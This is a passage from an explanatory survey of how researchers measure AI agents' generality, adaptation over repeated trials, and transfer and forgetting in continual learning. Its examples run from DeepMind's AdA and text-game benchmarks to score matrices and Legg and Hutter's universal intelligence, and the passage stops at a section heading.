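The framework assumes that all tasks share the same kinds of observation and action, that performance has upper and lower limits, that a probability distribution over the tasks exists, and that agents stay within their budgets. To show that no computer program can correctly decide in every case whether an agent is generally intelligent, Majumdar also assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions that a program can work with.

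Majumdar finds problems with definitions of generality that seem to need no task distribution. No agent can solve every problem if the problems include some that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Limiting the problems to solvable ones makes the definition depend on where the limit is set. "Human-level" doesn't help either, because people differ in ability and there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them.

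Generality is relative under this definition because the definition includes μ. Someone could reject the definition and instead compare agents by Pareto dominance over all tasks, which needs no weights but would leave most real agents unranked. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers a vast range of environments, but it also depends on a choice of distribution, one that gives simpler environments more weight.

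Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop an agent from counting as general. This applies more to pass marks than to averages. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others can change the average by at most 0.01. But if an agent must succeed on 90% of tasks and succeeds on exactly 90%, moving any weight from its successes to its failures makes it fail. Its score on the stricter measure, with δ = 0.1, could drop from 1 to 0 in the same way.

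## AdA: measuring how fast an agent adapts to a new task

XLand's zero-shot percentiles don't measure whether an agent that fails a new task at first can master it a few minutes later. An agent can only master some tasks this way, because it first has to find out how they work. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) learns such tasks.

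AdA plays an extended version of XLand with production rules, which make some objects vanish and others appear when a condition holds. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they are near each other. The software can hide these rules from the player. In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The player can only find out which objects to combine by trying different pairs.

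### Repeated trials with memory intact

Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. After a trial the software resets the world, but the agent's memory keeps what happened in earlier trials. The network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement is in-context adaptation. The agent gets k trials in all, and only the last one counts:

score after k trials = total reward in trial k / reference score

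The team ran separate tests with k equal to 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, and cleared the agent's memory between tests. Plotting the score against k gives an adaptation curve. The agent is told how many trials remain, so with k = 5 it can use the first four to explore. The curve starts at k = 1, where there is no later trial to explore for.

The team produced the reference scores by continuing to train AdA on the test tasks themselves. The reference for each task is the highest last-trial reward that this fine-tuned agent reached with any number of trials up to 13. It estimates what unlimited practice would achieve, and an agent can exceed it by chance or by being better than the fine-tuned agent. As with the original XLand reference, a score of 1 doesn't mean perfect play.

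The main test set has 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues usually summarised an agent's scores on it by the 20th percentile. They preferred this to an average because it rewards covering many tasks, not progress on a few outliers. An agent can still do well on this measure while failing completely on almost a fifth of the tasks. The team often reported the median as well, and found that larger networks raised the 20th percentile more than the median.

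With more trials, AdA's last-trial score rose on over 80% of the test tasks, with an especially large gain on the second trial. Given only one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so its later gains didn't come from a poor start. AdA had trained with up to six trials per task, and agents trained this way stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents that had a longer memory and trained with up to 24 trials kept improving in tests of over 30 minutes. A plateau in an agent's score may therefore reflect its training rather than the limits of the task.

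The team chose AdA's training settings using a single "adaptation metric", based on the agent's median score on a set of hand-written tasks for each k. One version of the agent ranked above another only if its scores were a Pareto improvement across the values of k, the same rule that XLand applied to percentiles. The team then turned this ranking into a number by Nash averaging, with an opponent who chooses k instead of a task.

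Nash averaging can rank one version above another even when neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, although Bauer and colleagues state that such versions tie. Suppose one version improves from 0.3 to 0.9 with practice and another from 0.4 to 0.5. Both do worst with one trial, so the opponent always chooses k = 1, and the second version wins by 0.4 to 0.3. If every version improves with practice and the scores for each k are not rescaled, this metric depends only on first attempts.

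### The comparison with people

The team compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written single-player tasks. The players first completed 23 training tasks of increasing difficulty to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand. They saw the same first-person view as AdA, but at a higher resolution, and they had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial.

Testers can't clear a person's memory as they can an agent's, so each player attempted each task with only one value of k (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). The points on the human curve therefore come from different people. Each player did the tasks in a different order, to even out the benefit of experience from earlier tasks. Technical problems interrupted 3.4% of the 3,000 attempts, which left an average of 19.3 results for each combination of task and k.

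The median last-trial score across the 30 tasks rose with k for both AdA and the human players. On most tasks, AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the human score, especially over the first few trials. The median does not show differences in which tasks each could solve. People solved Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA did not. Situations like this are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that people did not, probably because the task needs precise control.

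The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The reference scores also came from a version of AdA, which controlled the avatar in its own way. The team therefore redrew the curves after dividing each group's scores by that group's maximum. This removes differences in level but keeps the shape of the curves. If one group improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and another from 0.4 to 0.8, both rescaled curves go from 0.5 to 1.

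The rescaled curves are a reasonable way to compare how many trials each group needs to approach its own best score. They can't show who plays better, since a player stuck at 0.05 would get a rescaled score of 1 from the start. The study is good evidence that AdA adapts to tasks of this kind in about as many trials as people do. It doesn't show that AdA needs as little experience overall as people do, since AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

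### Four summaries of the same trials

Suppose two agents each get four trials on a task where a perfect score is 1. Agent A scores 0.7 every time. Agent B scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Summary | Calculation | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-trial score | Trial 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Improvement | Trial 4 minus trial 1 | 0 | 0.7 | B |
| Total score | Sum of all trials | 2.8 | 2.0 | A |
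| Regret | 4 minus the sum | 1.2 | 2.0 | A |

Regret is the reward an agent misses by not playing perfectly from the start. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, define it for T attempts at one task as

regret = T × (best possible average return) − (expected total return)

Total score and regret always rank agents the same way on a single task. Regret also shows how much room for improvement remains, but only if the tester knows the best possible return. Even an ideal learner usually has some regret, because regret compares it with a player who already knows the task.

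The number of trials can change which agent has the higher total. If A continued to score 0.7 and B 0.8, their totals would be equal after 12 trials, and B would lead from then on. A tester who cares about long use should therefore run a long test, since a short one would include B's early exploration but miss most of its benefit.

Improvement is the least reliable of the four on its own. An agent that scores 0.1 on every trial has an improvement of 0, the same as A, although A may already know the task and the other agent may be unable to learn it. A weak first trial also inflates improvement. If B scored 0.7 on its first trial and its other scores stayed the same, it would be a better agent, but its improvement would fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

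The last-trial score avoids this problem but ignores earlier trials, so an agent that scores 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 ties with B. Early failures may not matter in a simulation, but they do for a robot that breaks something whenever it tests a wrong guess. Showing the whole curve is safest because readers can see both the early scores and the final one.

### Second chances, memory and recognition

Agents built on language models can also learn without changing their weights, by using a record of earlier attempts in their input text. Many tests count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so scores rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in six attempts 74% of the time.

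*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by letting an agent retry without memory. In one experiment, the agent had up to five attempts at each of 100 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering test. With no memory of its failures, it solved 36% after one attempt and 50% after five. With Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on each failure and reads them before trying again, it reached 49%. Without the control for retries, the notes would have appeared to add 13 points.

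The notes did help in some other tests. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4 nano solved 39% of tasks within six attempts without memory and 55% with Reflexion, but GLM-4.7-FlashX fell from 50% to 46%. All methods shared the same first attempt in each case, so none could benefit from a luckier start. Bai and colleagues also found cases where the notes kept an agent on a wrong approach while a fresh attempt succeeded.

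The same idea works for agents that keep notes or skills from one task to the next. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs each agent with and without access to what it stored earlier, keeping the model, instructions, tools and limits the same. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) compares an agent that retries each task and learns only from those failures with one that gets a single attempt but carries experience over from other tasks. This comparison helps distinguish the benefit of extra attempts from the benefit of experience on other tasks.

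An agent may also improve because it recognises a familiar task. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning in language models that see a few examples. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it knows from training, which can work even if the labels are wrong. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. Larger models and more examples improved task learning but not recognition.

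One control for repeated attempts is to remove the feedback. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. They gave the model its previous answers with a numerical reward for each step. It solved 90% of the problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49% for independent attempts. Setting all the rewards to zero, or keeping only the last three attempts, lowered performance. Asking for a different answer each time without rewards did much worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

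Song and colleagues also asked a model to write the abstracts of papers that appeared after its training ended. Its score for matching the real text kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores of methods such as Reflexion soon levelled off. This is stronger evidence of learning than the Game of 24 because the model could not have remembered these abstracts.

Another control is advice based only on the rules. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares strategies that models wrote from the rules alone with strategies they wrote from the rules and five games of experience. In a version of Twenty Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.264 without a strategy, 0.281 with one based on experience and 0.137 with one based only on the rules. In Who is Undercover, a game of hidden roles, it won 12.5% of games without a strategy, 15.6% with the experience-based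 one and 31.3% with the rules-only one. Experience appeared to help in both games, but in the second the rules-only strategy helped more. Eight human players improved faster and more steadily than the models, which are now old.

### Training language models to adapt

Lin and colleagues trained language models to learn across three attempts, much as DeepMind trained AdA. They trained the models on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, and tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their method, ORBIT, rewards the model for successes over all three attempts. As a control, they trained the same model on the same games but rewarded it for single attempts.

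| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen3-8B) | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

In Mastermind, only ORBIT improved on the original model. In the mazes, ordinary training accounts for 23 of the 33 percentage points that ORBIT gained, so comparing ORBIT only with the original model would exaggerate how much it had learned to adapt. Larger ORBIT models improved most on the third attempt, while the largest did slightly worse on the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that the largest model gave up some early success to explore. If so, a zero-shot score would penalize exploration that helps on later attempts.

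An agent can also learn during its first attempt. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested StepLearn, which turns feedback into guidance after individual steps instead of waiting for the attempt to end. With GPT-5-mini, it averaged 59.9% success over five rounds of web tasks and 84.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In most settings, it already outperformed other methods on the first attempt. Subtracting the first round's score from the last round's would miss that part of the benefit.

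### Games that models have not seen before

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which an agent plays the same text adventure several times from an identical start. The score is the total over all attempts divided by the highest possible total, so agent A in the earlier example would get 0.7 and agent B 0.5. The paper's own method, which rewrites the agent's instructions and memory after each attempt, won two of the games, and no other method tested won any. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used similar games and reported both the average over 50 attempts and the score on the last, so its results reflect points lost in early attempts as well as final performance.

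These adventures are public, so a model may have read about them in training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 newly written text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is a known maximum for 14 of the games. The gain in the table is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few.

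| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. But the difference in gain is small, and the no-memory control suggests that the measure is noisy. An agent that can't learn between attempts should have a gain near zero, but Claude Opus 5 had a gain of −5.1 when it started every attempt without memory. With full records of earlier attempts, its gain was 11.4. Without memory, its best attempt averaged 53.4, compared with 36.6 across all its attempts, so the best-attempt column partly reflects luck.

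The human record has a similar problem. Li and colleagues took the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, but averaged each model's results over three runs. The average student's best attempt scored below the best attempts of ten of the eleven models in the main comparison. The students could not use code, while the models could write programs to work out the rules.

The models in the table all used OpenCode, a program that lets a model run commands and manage files. With Claude Code instead, the best-attempt score of Claude Opus 5 rose from 74.5 to 81.8 and its gain from 21.3 to 27.1, so the results depend on the software as well as the model.

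In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changes, and measured the average rise in score per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5's average rise fell from 4.90 points in the unchanging versions to 2.23 in the changing ones, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Sonnet apparently relied more than Opus on remembering what had worked in one particular case. In a simple example of this from the logs, GPT-5 Mini kept serving a king the first dish on the menu even though the menu had changed.

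Learn2Play is a better test of learning than of breadth. Its score is a weighted average over games, with half the weight on the five hardest. An agent with full marks on those five and zero on the other 15 would average 50, about the same as the model Kimi K3, which scored 50.2. The same agent would score 0 on AdA's 20th percentile measure.

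## Transfer and forgetting when tasks are learned in sequence

AdA's weights stay fixed during a test and testers clear its memory between tests, so learning one test task can't affect its performance on another. In an agent that keeps training, changing a neural network's weights to suit a new task can destroy its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Earlier training can also help. For instance, a robot that has learned to push a block may learn faster how to push a door. The study of systems that learn tasks one after another is called continual or lifelong learning.

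### The score matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed testing a system on every task each time it finishes learning one. The results form a matrix R, where R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After task 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After task 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
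| After task 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The agent scores 0.8 on task 1 just after learning it, but 0.5 by the end. Its score on task 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.3 before it trains on that task.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato summarised the matrix with three numbers. If there are T tasks and b(i) is the untrained score on task i, these are

final average = sum of R(T,i) over all tasks / T

backward transfer = sum of [R(T,i) − R(i,i)] over tasks 1 to T−1 / (T−1)

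forward transfer = sum of [R(i−1,i) − b(i)] over tasks 2 to T / (T−1)

The final average in the example is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence. Here it is [(0.5 − 0.8) + (0.7 − 0.9)] / 2 = −0.25, and a negative value indicates forgetting. Forward transfer is the average amount by which training on earlier tasks raises the score on a task before the agent trains on it. Here it is [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.1)] / 2 = 0.15.

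Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured forgetting from the best earlier score instead:

forgetting of task j = highest earlier score on task j − final score on task j

In the example, forgetting is 0.3 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2. The average is 0.25, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. The two measures differ when learning a later task improves the score on an earlier one. If the scores on a task go from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, backward transfer is −0.2 but forgetting is 0.3, because forgetting is measured from the peak of 0.8. The highest of many noisy scores is often a lucky one, so this measure tends to overestimate forgetting in long sequences.

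A system can also avoid forgetting by barely changing, but then it learns new tasks badly. Chaudhry and colleagues called this intransigence and measured it as the gap between the system's score on a task just after training on it and the score of a reference model trained on data from all the tasks so far.

### Continual World and the speed of learning

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer is a zero-shot measure, so it misses an agent that starts a new task no better than before but learns it faster. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, compared whole learning curves instead. Their formula for each task is

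forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B)

where A is the agent's average success rate over the whole of its training on the task, and B is the same average for an agent that learns only that task from scratch. Each average is the area under a learning curve. If B is 0.5 and A is 0.6, forward transfer is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Forward transfer on this scale can't exceed 1, but it can be very negative. An agent that never succeeds gets −4 when B is 0.8, but only −0.25 when B is 0.2. Failures on easy tasks can therefore heavily affect an average over many tasks.

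Continual World has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering a nail and closing a tap. The agent learns all ten in order and then repeats the sequence, training for a million steps on each task each time. The table shows results for plain fine-tuning (the baseline) and four of the seven continual-learning methods tested. The scores just after training are the sum of the final average and forgetting.

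| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn, learned the tasks almost as well as PackNet but then forgot nearly all of what it had learned. L2 penalises all changes to the weights, while EWC mainly penalises changes to the weights that matter for earlier tasks. Both prevented forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn. Perfect Memory keeps all its past experience and continues to train on it. Its forgetting was low (0.07) only because it had learned so little.

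PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes that part. It had the best final average, but it needs the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task.

No method got close to the forward transfer of 0.46 that Wołczyk and colleagues estimated was possible, based on the most helpful single earlier task in each case. Fine-tuning's forward transfer fell from 0.32 on the first pass through the ten tasks to 0.08 when the agent repeated them. The team suggested that the network may have become less able to learn, or that the methods may interfere with exploration.

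Other papers, such as *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), define forward transfer as the accuracy just after training on a task minus the accuracy of a separate model trained only on that task. The term can therefore mean a better start, faster learning or a better result, and figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the amount of training data also matters, because with plenty of it a model reaches its limit on a task without help from earlier tasks.

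### DARPA's comparison with single-task experts

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a lifelong learning programme in 2018. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes five metrics for the programme. Three measure retention, forward transfer and backward transfer. The other two compare the agent with a single-task expert, the same kind of agent trained on only one task. Relative performance compares their scores after similar amounts of training, and sample efficiency also accounts for how quickly each reaches its best level.

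The comparison with an expert is useful because the score matrix has no standard for how well an agent should have learned a task. For example, one system in the programme, META-KFO, classified objects in simulated homes and was designed to learn new tasks quickly. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) reports a sample efficiency of 3.40 for META-KFO, where 1 means equal to the expert. The system's forward transfer was exactly 1.00, which means none, because the programme measured transfer before the system had seen any data from the new task. It also forgot far more than the same team's other design.

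The programme tested 18 system configurations on tasks such as simulated driving, flying drones and playing StarCraft. Baker and colleagues found that 13 met the threshold for forward transfer but only 3 met the threshold for retention. A configuration failed on retention if it showed any forgetting on average, a standard that they accepted could be too strict.

The programme originally measured transfer by dividing the score on a task after learning another task by the score before. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 then counts as 5, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as only 1.8. Scores near zero occurred in practice, so the team added an alternative, (after − before) / (after + before), which gives 0.67 and 0.29 for the same two cases. This avoids enormous values, but any rise from exactly 0, however small, gets the maximum score of 1.

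### Retention without breadth

An agent that learns nothing can score better on backward transfer and forgetting than one that learns. If every entry in its matrix is 0.1, both scores are 0, better than those of the agent in the three-task example. But its final average is only 0.1, compared with 0.70 for the agent in the example.

Learning a task badly at first also improves backward transfer. If the agent in the example had scored 0.5 instead of 0.8 just after learning task 1, its backward transfer would be −0.10 instead of −0.25, with the same final scores. The final average makes up for this only in part, because it combines two things:

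final average = average score just after training + backward transfer × (T − 1) / T

In the example, this is 0.87 − 0.17 = 0.70. An agent that learned every task to 0.70 and stayed at that level would have the same final average.

Using a separate network for each task removes forgetting entirely. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared small separate networks with a single larger one on two sets of 20 handwritten-digit tasks. Each task in the first set rotated the digits by a different angle, and each task in the second rearranged the pixels in a different fixed pattern.

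| Tasks and system | Final average | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, one network | 0.53 | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| Rotated digits, separate networks | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearranged pixels, one network | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Rearranged pixels, separate networks | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The separate networks had the higher final average on rotated digits, although each had to do only one task. Agent57 would also show no forgetting across the 57 Atari games, because it learns each game separately.

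The zeros for forward transfer are also misleading because they exclude any benefit from copying. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato started each new network as a copy of the previous one, but the formula used scores measured before the copying. On the tasks with rearranged pixels, accuracy just after training rose from 18% on the first task to 57% on the last. These tasks should be about equally hard for this type of network, so the later networks probably benefited from the copying.

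High forward transfer may only show that the tasks are similar. The single network had a forward transfer of 0.43 on rotated digits, because a network that can read a digit at one angle can often read it at a slightly different one. The same design had almost no forward transfer when the tasks rearranged the pixels instead. An agent trained on 20 near copies of one task could have excellent transfer, no forgetting and a high final average while being able to do only one thing.

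Readers need an agent's score on each task both just after it trained on that task and at the end of the sequence, to separate forgetting from poor learning. Comparing both scores with those of an agent trained on that task alone shows whether the rest of the sequence helped or hindered. Readers also need to know how different the tasks are and whether the agent had a separate network for each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that methods should be compared on the same sequence of tasks and with the same storage. It notes that on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, plain fine-tuning can beat specialised lifelong-learning methods on forward transfer while retaining less.

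### The order of the tasks

All these numbers also depend on the order of the tasks. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained systems to predict the movements of nearby road users in four settings: urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. They tried all 24 possible orders with four algorithms and three runs each, for a total of 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on each task just after training.

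Almost all of this came from the starting task. The urban merge had the least data, and the systems could not learn it well from scratch, so when it came first, they began with a large error and later appeared to improve a great deal. Li and colleagues used a version of backward transfer that averages over earlier tasks at every stage, which gives the first of four tasks 11/18 of the weight in the starting scores. As a result, on one of the accuracy measures, ranking the algorithms by improvement gave a different winner from ranking them by final error.

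Final error also separated the algorithms better. On this measure, the best algorithm led the second-best by more than the typical variation between runs in 16 or 17 of the 24 task orders, compared with 2 to 11 for the other measures. The top algorithm on a benchmark with a single fixed order may therefore be first by chance, particularly if the benchmark relies on backward transfer.

Some task orders cause less forgetting than others. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found in experiments that forgetting grew as similar tasks were placed further apart in the sequence. *GRID* (2025) found that language models forgot less when hard tasks came before easy ones. A developer who can choose the order could use these findings to improve a score without improving the learning method. Averaging over many orders prevents this, but the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four tasks to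 over 3.6 million for ten.

### Language models and robots that keep training

A language model already has many abilities before it trains on a new task, so researchers usually measure forgetting against the starting model. *TSRL* (2026), on training language-model agents, defines forgetting as the score on earlier abilities after the new training minus the score before, so a negative number means the model got worse. This measure requires only two rounds of testing, but it can detect losses only in the abilities tested.

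The drop in performance varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that found drops of about 2% and, after training on a series of tasks, about 10% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. A lower score does not always mean that the model has lost the ability. One of the listed studies found that fine-tuning had mainly changed which task the model inferred from a prompt.

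The training method strongly affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from rewards. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama and Qwen models, with tasks in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did as well or better on the new task. The paper traced the advantage to training on the model's own answers.

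Comparing two finished models could be unfair if one had trained harder on the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted their scores on the new task against their scores on older abilities. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task still came only with substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics. Reinforcement learning may be slower, however. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer science questions faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, although it forgot more.

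*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on a longer series of tasks. Agents trained in five environments one after another did about as well as agents trained on all five together. But they forgot noticeably on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on a search-based question-answering task, which training in the other environments did little to help.

Large robot models now seem much less prone to forgetting than the small networks in Continual World. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when models that process images and instructions learned robot tasks one after another through plain fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on LIBERO with models that learn from demonstrations. Such models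 may be able to do part of a task before training on it, so a high final score doesn't necessarily mean they learned the sequence well. Their starting scores need to be reported alongside their final ones.

### Agents that store their experience

Agents that learn by keeping records instead of changing their weights can also forget, because new records can crowd out or contradict useful old ones. *LifeMem* (2026) gives a score matrix for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, as it worked through nine sets of tasks with a memory system called Synapse. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

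| Task set | Just after learning it | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.51 | 44.78 |
| ScienceWorld | 35.25 | 35.25 |
| API-Bank | 45.42 | 36.64 |
| HotPotQA | 36.00 | 31.00 |
| ToolQA | 71.25 | 68.75 |

Backward transfer over the whole sequence was about −3.1 percentage points by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, and the final average was 39.2%. *LifeMem* divides each change by the earlier score, which makes the average loss about 7%. Forgetting on ScienceWorld was 2.88 points when measured from its peak of 38.13, reached partway through the sequence, although the score otherwise appears unaffected.

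Filling in a full matrix takes a lot of computation when agents need many steps per task. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead retested agents on a single task at intervals while they worked through others. In the coding tests, each agent attempted the repeated task, did five tasks chosen to help with it, and attempted it again. The agent then did 100 more tasks, returning to the repeated task along the way. In the harder condition, 70% of those 100 tasks were likely to interfere with the repeated one.

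All eight agents tested are based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HippoRAG-v2 retrieves records of past tasks, while AutoSkill turns them into reusable skills. Their results in the harder condition are in percentage points. The gain from the five helpful tasks can be calculated from the other three figures.

| Measure | HippoRAG-v2 | AutoSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the five helpful tasks | 17.2 | 7.2 |
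| Later rises above that level | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Later falls below that level (forgetting) | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| Average later gain over the first attempt | 7.0 | 6.7 |

HippoRAG-v2 forgot twice as much as AutoSkill, but it had first gained more than twice as much. On later attempts, both scored about 7 points higher than at the start. Part of the forgetting score is noise, because the method averages rises and falls separately. An agent that scored 10 points above its earlier level half the time and 10 points below it otherwise would show 5 points of forgetting without any lasting loss.

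The methods differed more clearly in average performance over all the tasks. The model scored 67.7% without memory, 67.9% with HippoRAG-v2 and 71.0% with AutoSkill, so HippoRAG-v2's large gain on the repeated task barely raised the average over the whole sequence.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave eight agents five interfering tasks followed by five helpful ones. After the helpful tasks, seven of the eight improved on the repeated task, recovering some of the lost performance. A low score at one point in a sequence may therefore reflect the agent's most recent tasks more than everything it has learned.

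The team also built a filter that checks whether each stored item is relevant before an agent uses it. The filter reduced forgetting for all three agents tested, in every condition. But AutoSkill's average performance on the coding tasks fell by 2.2 points in the easier condition and 3.3 in the harder one.

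## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In every test described so far, someone chose the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score that covers every environment a computer could simulate. They informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they distilled from psychologists' definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Because the definition stresses the range of environments, the formula that Legg and Hutter built from it also measures generality.

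### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter explain their framework with a game of two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, a guess of 1 is right half the time, and guesses of 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 earns an average of 1/2 per round, while guessing at random earns 1/3. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, a guess of 2 would be right 81% of the time, and an agent that kept count of the heads could learn this during play.

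Formally, an environment is a probability measure that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. It must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate these probabilities. The environment can involve chance, since a short program can give the odds for two coins even though it can't predict the tosses. The goal needs no separate description because the environment determines the rewards.

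If the coin game went on forever, always guessing 1 and guessing randomly would both earn an infinite return. Discounting would make the returns finite, but with a discount factor of 0.95 an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The coin game meets this condition if the prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing 1 then has an expected return of 1/2, and guessing randomly has an expected return of 1/3.

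The weight of each environment depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has a very high K because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Two fair coins make a simple environment, and coins with a bias of 0.7316 make a slightly more complex one, since the program has to include that number. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

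The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in environment μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less. Going from total failure to a perfect score in the more complex environment adds only as much as gaining about 0.001 in the simpler one.

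### Why simplicity and not difficulty

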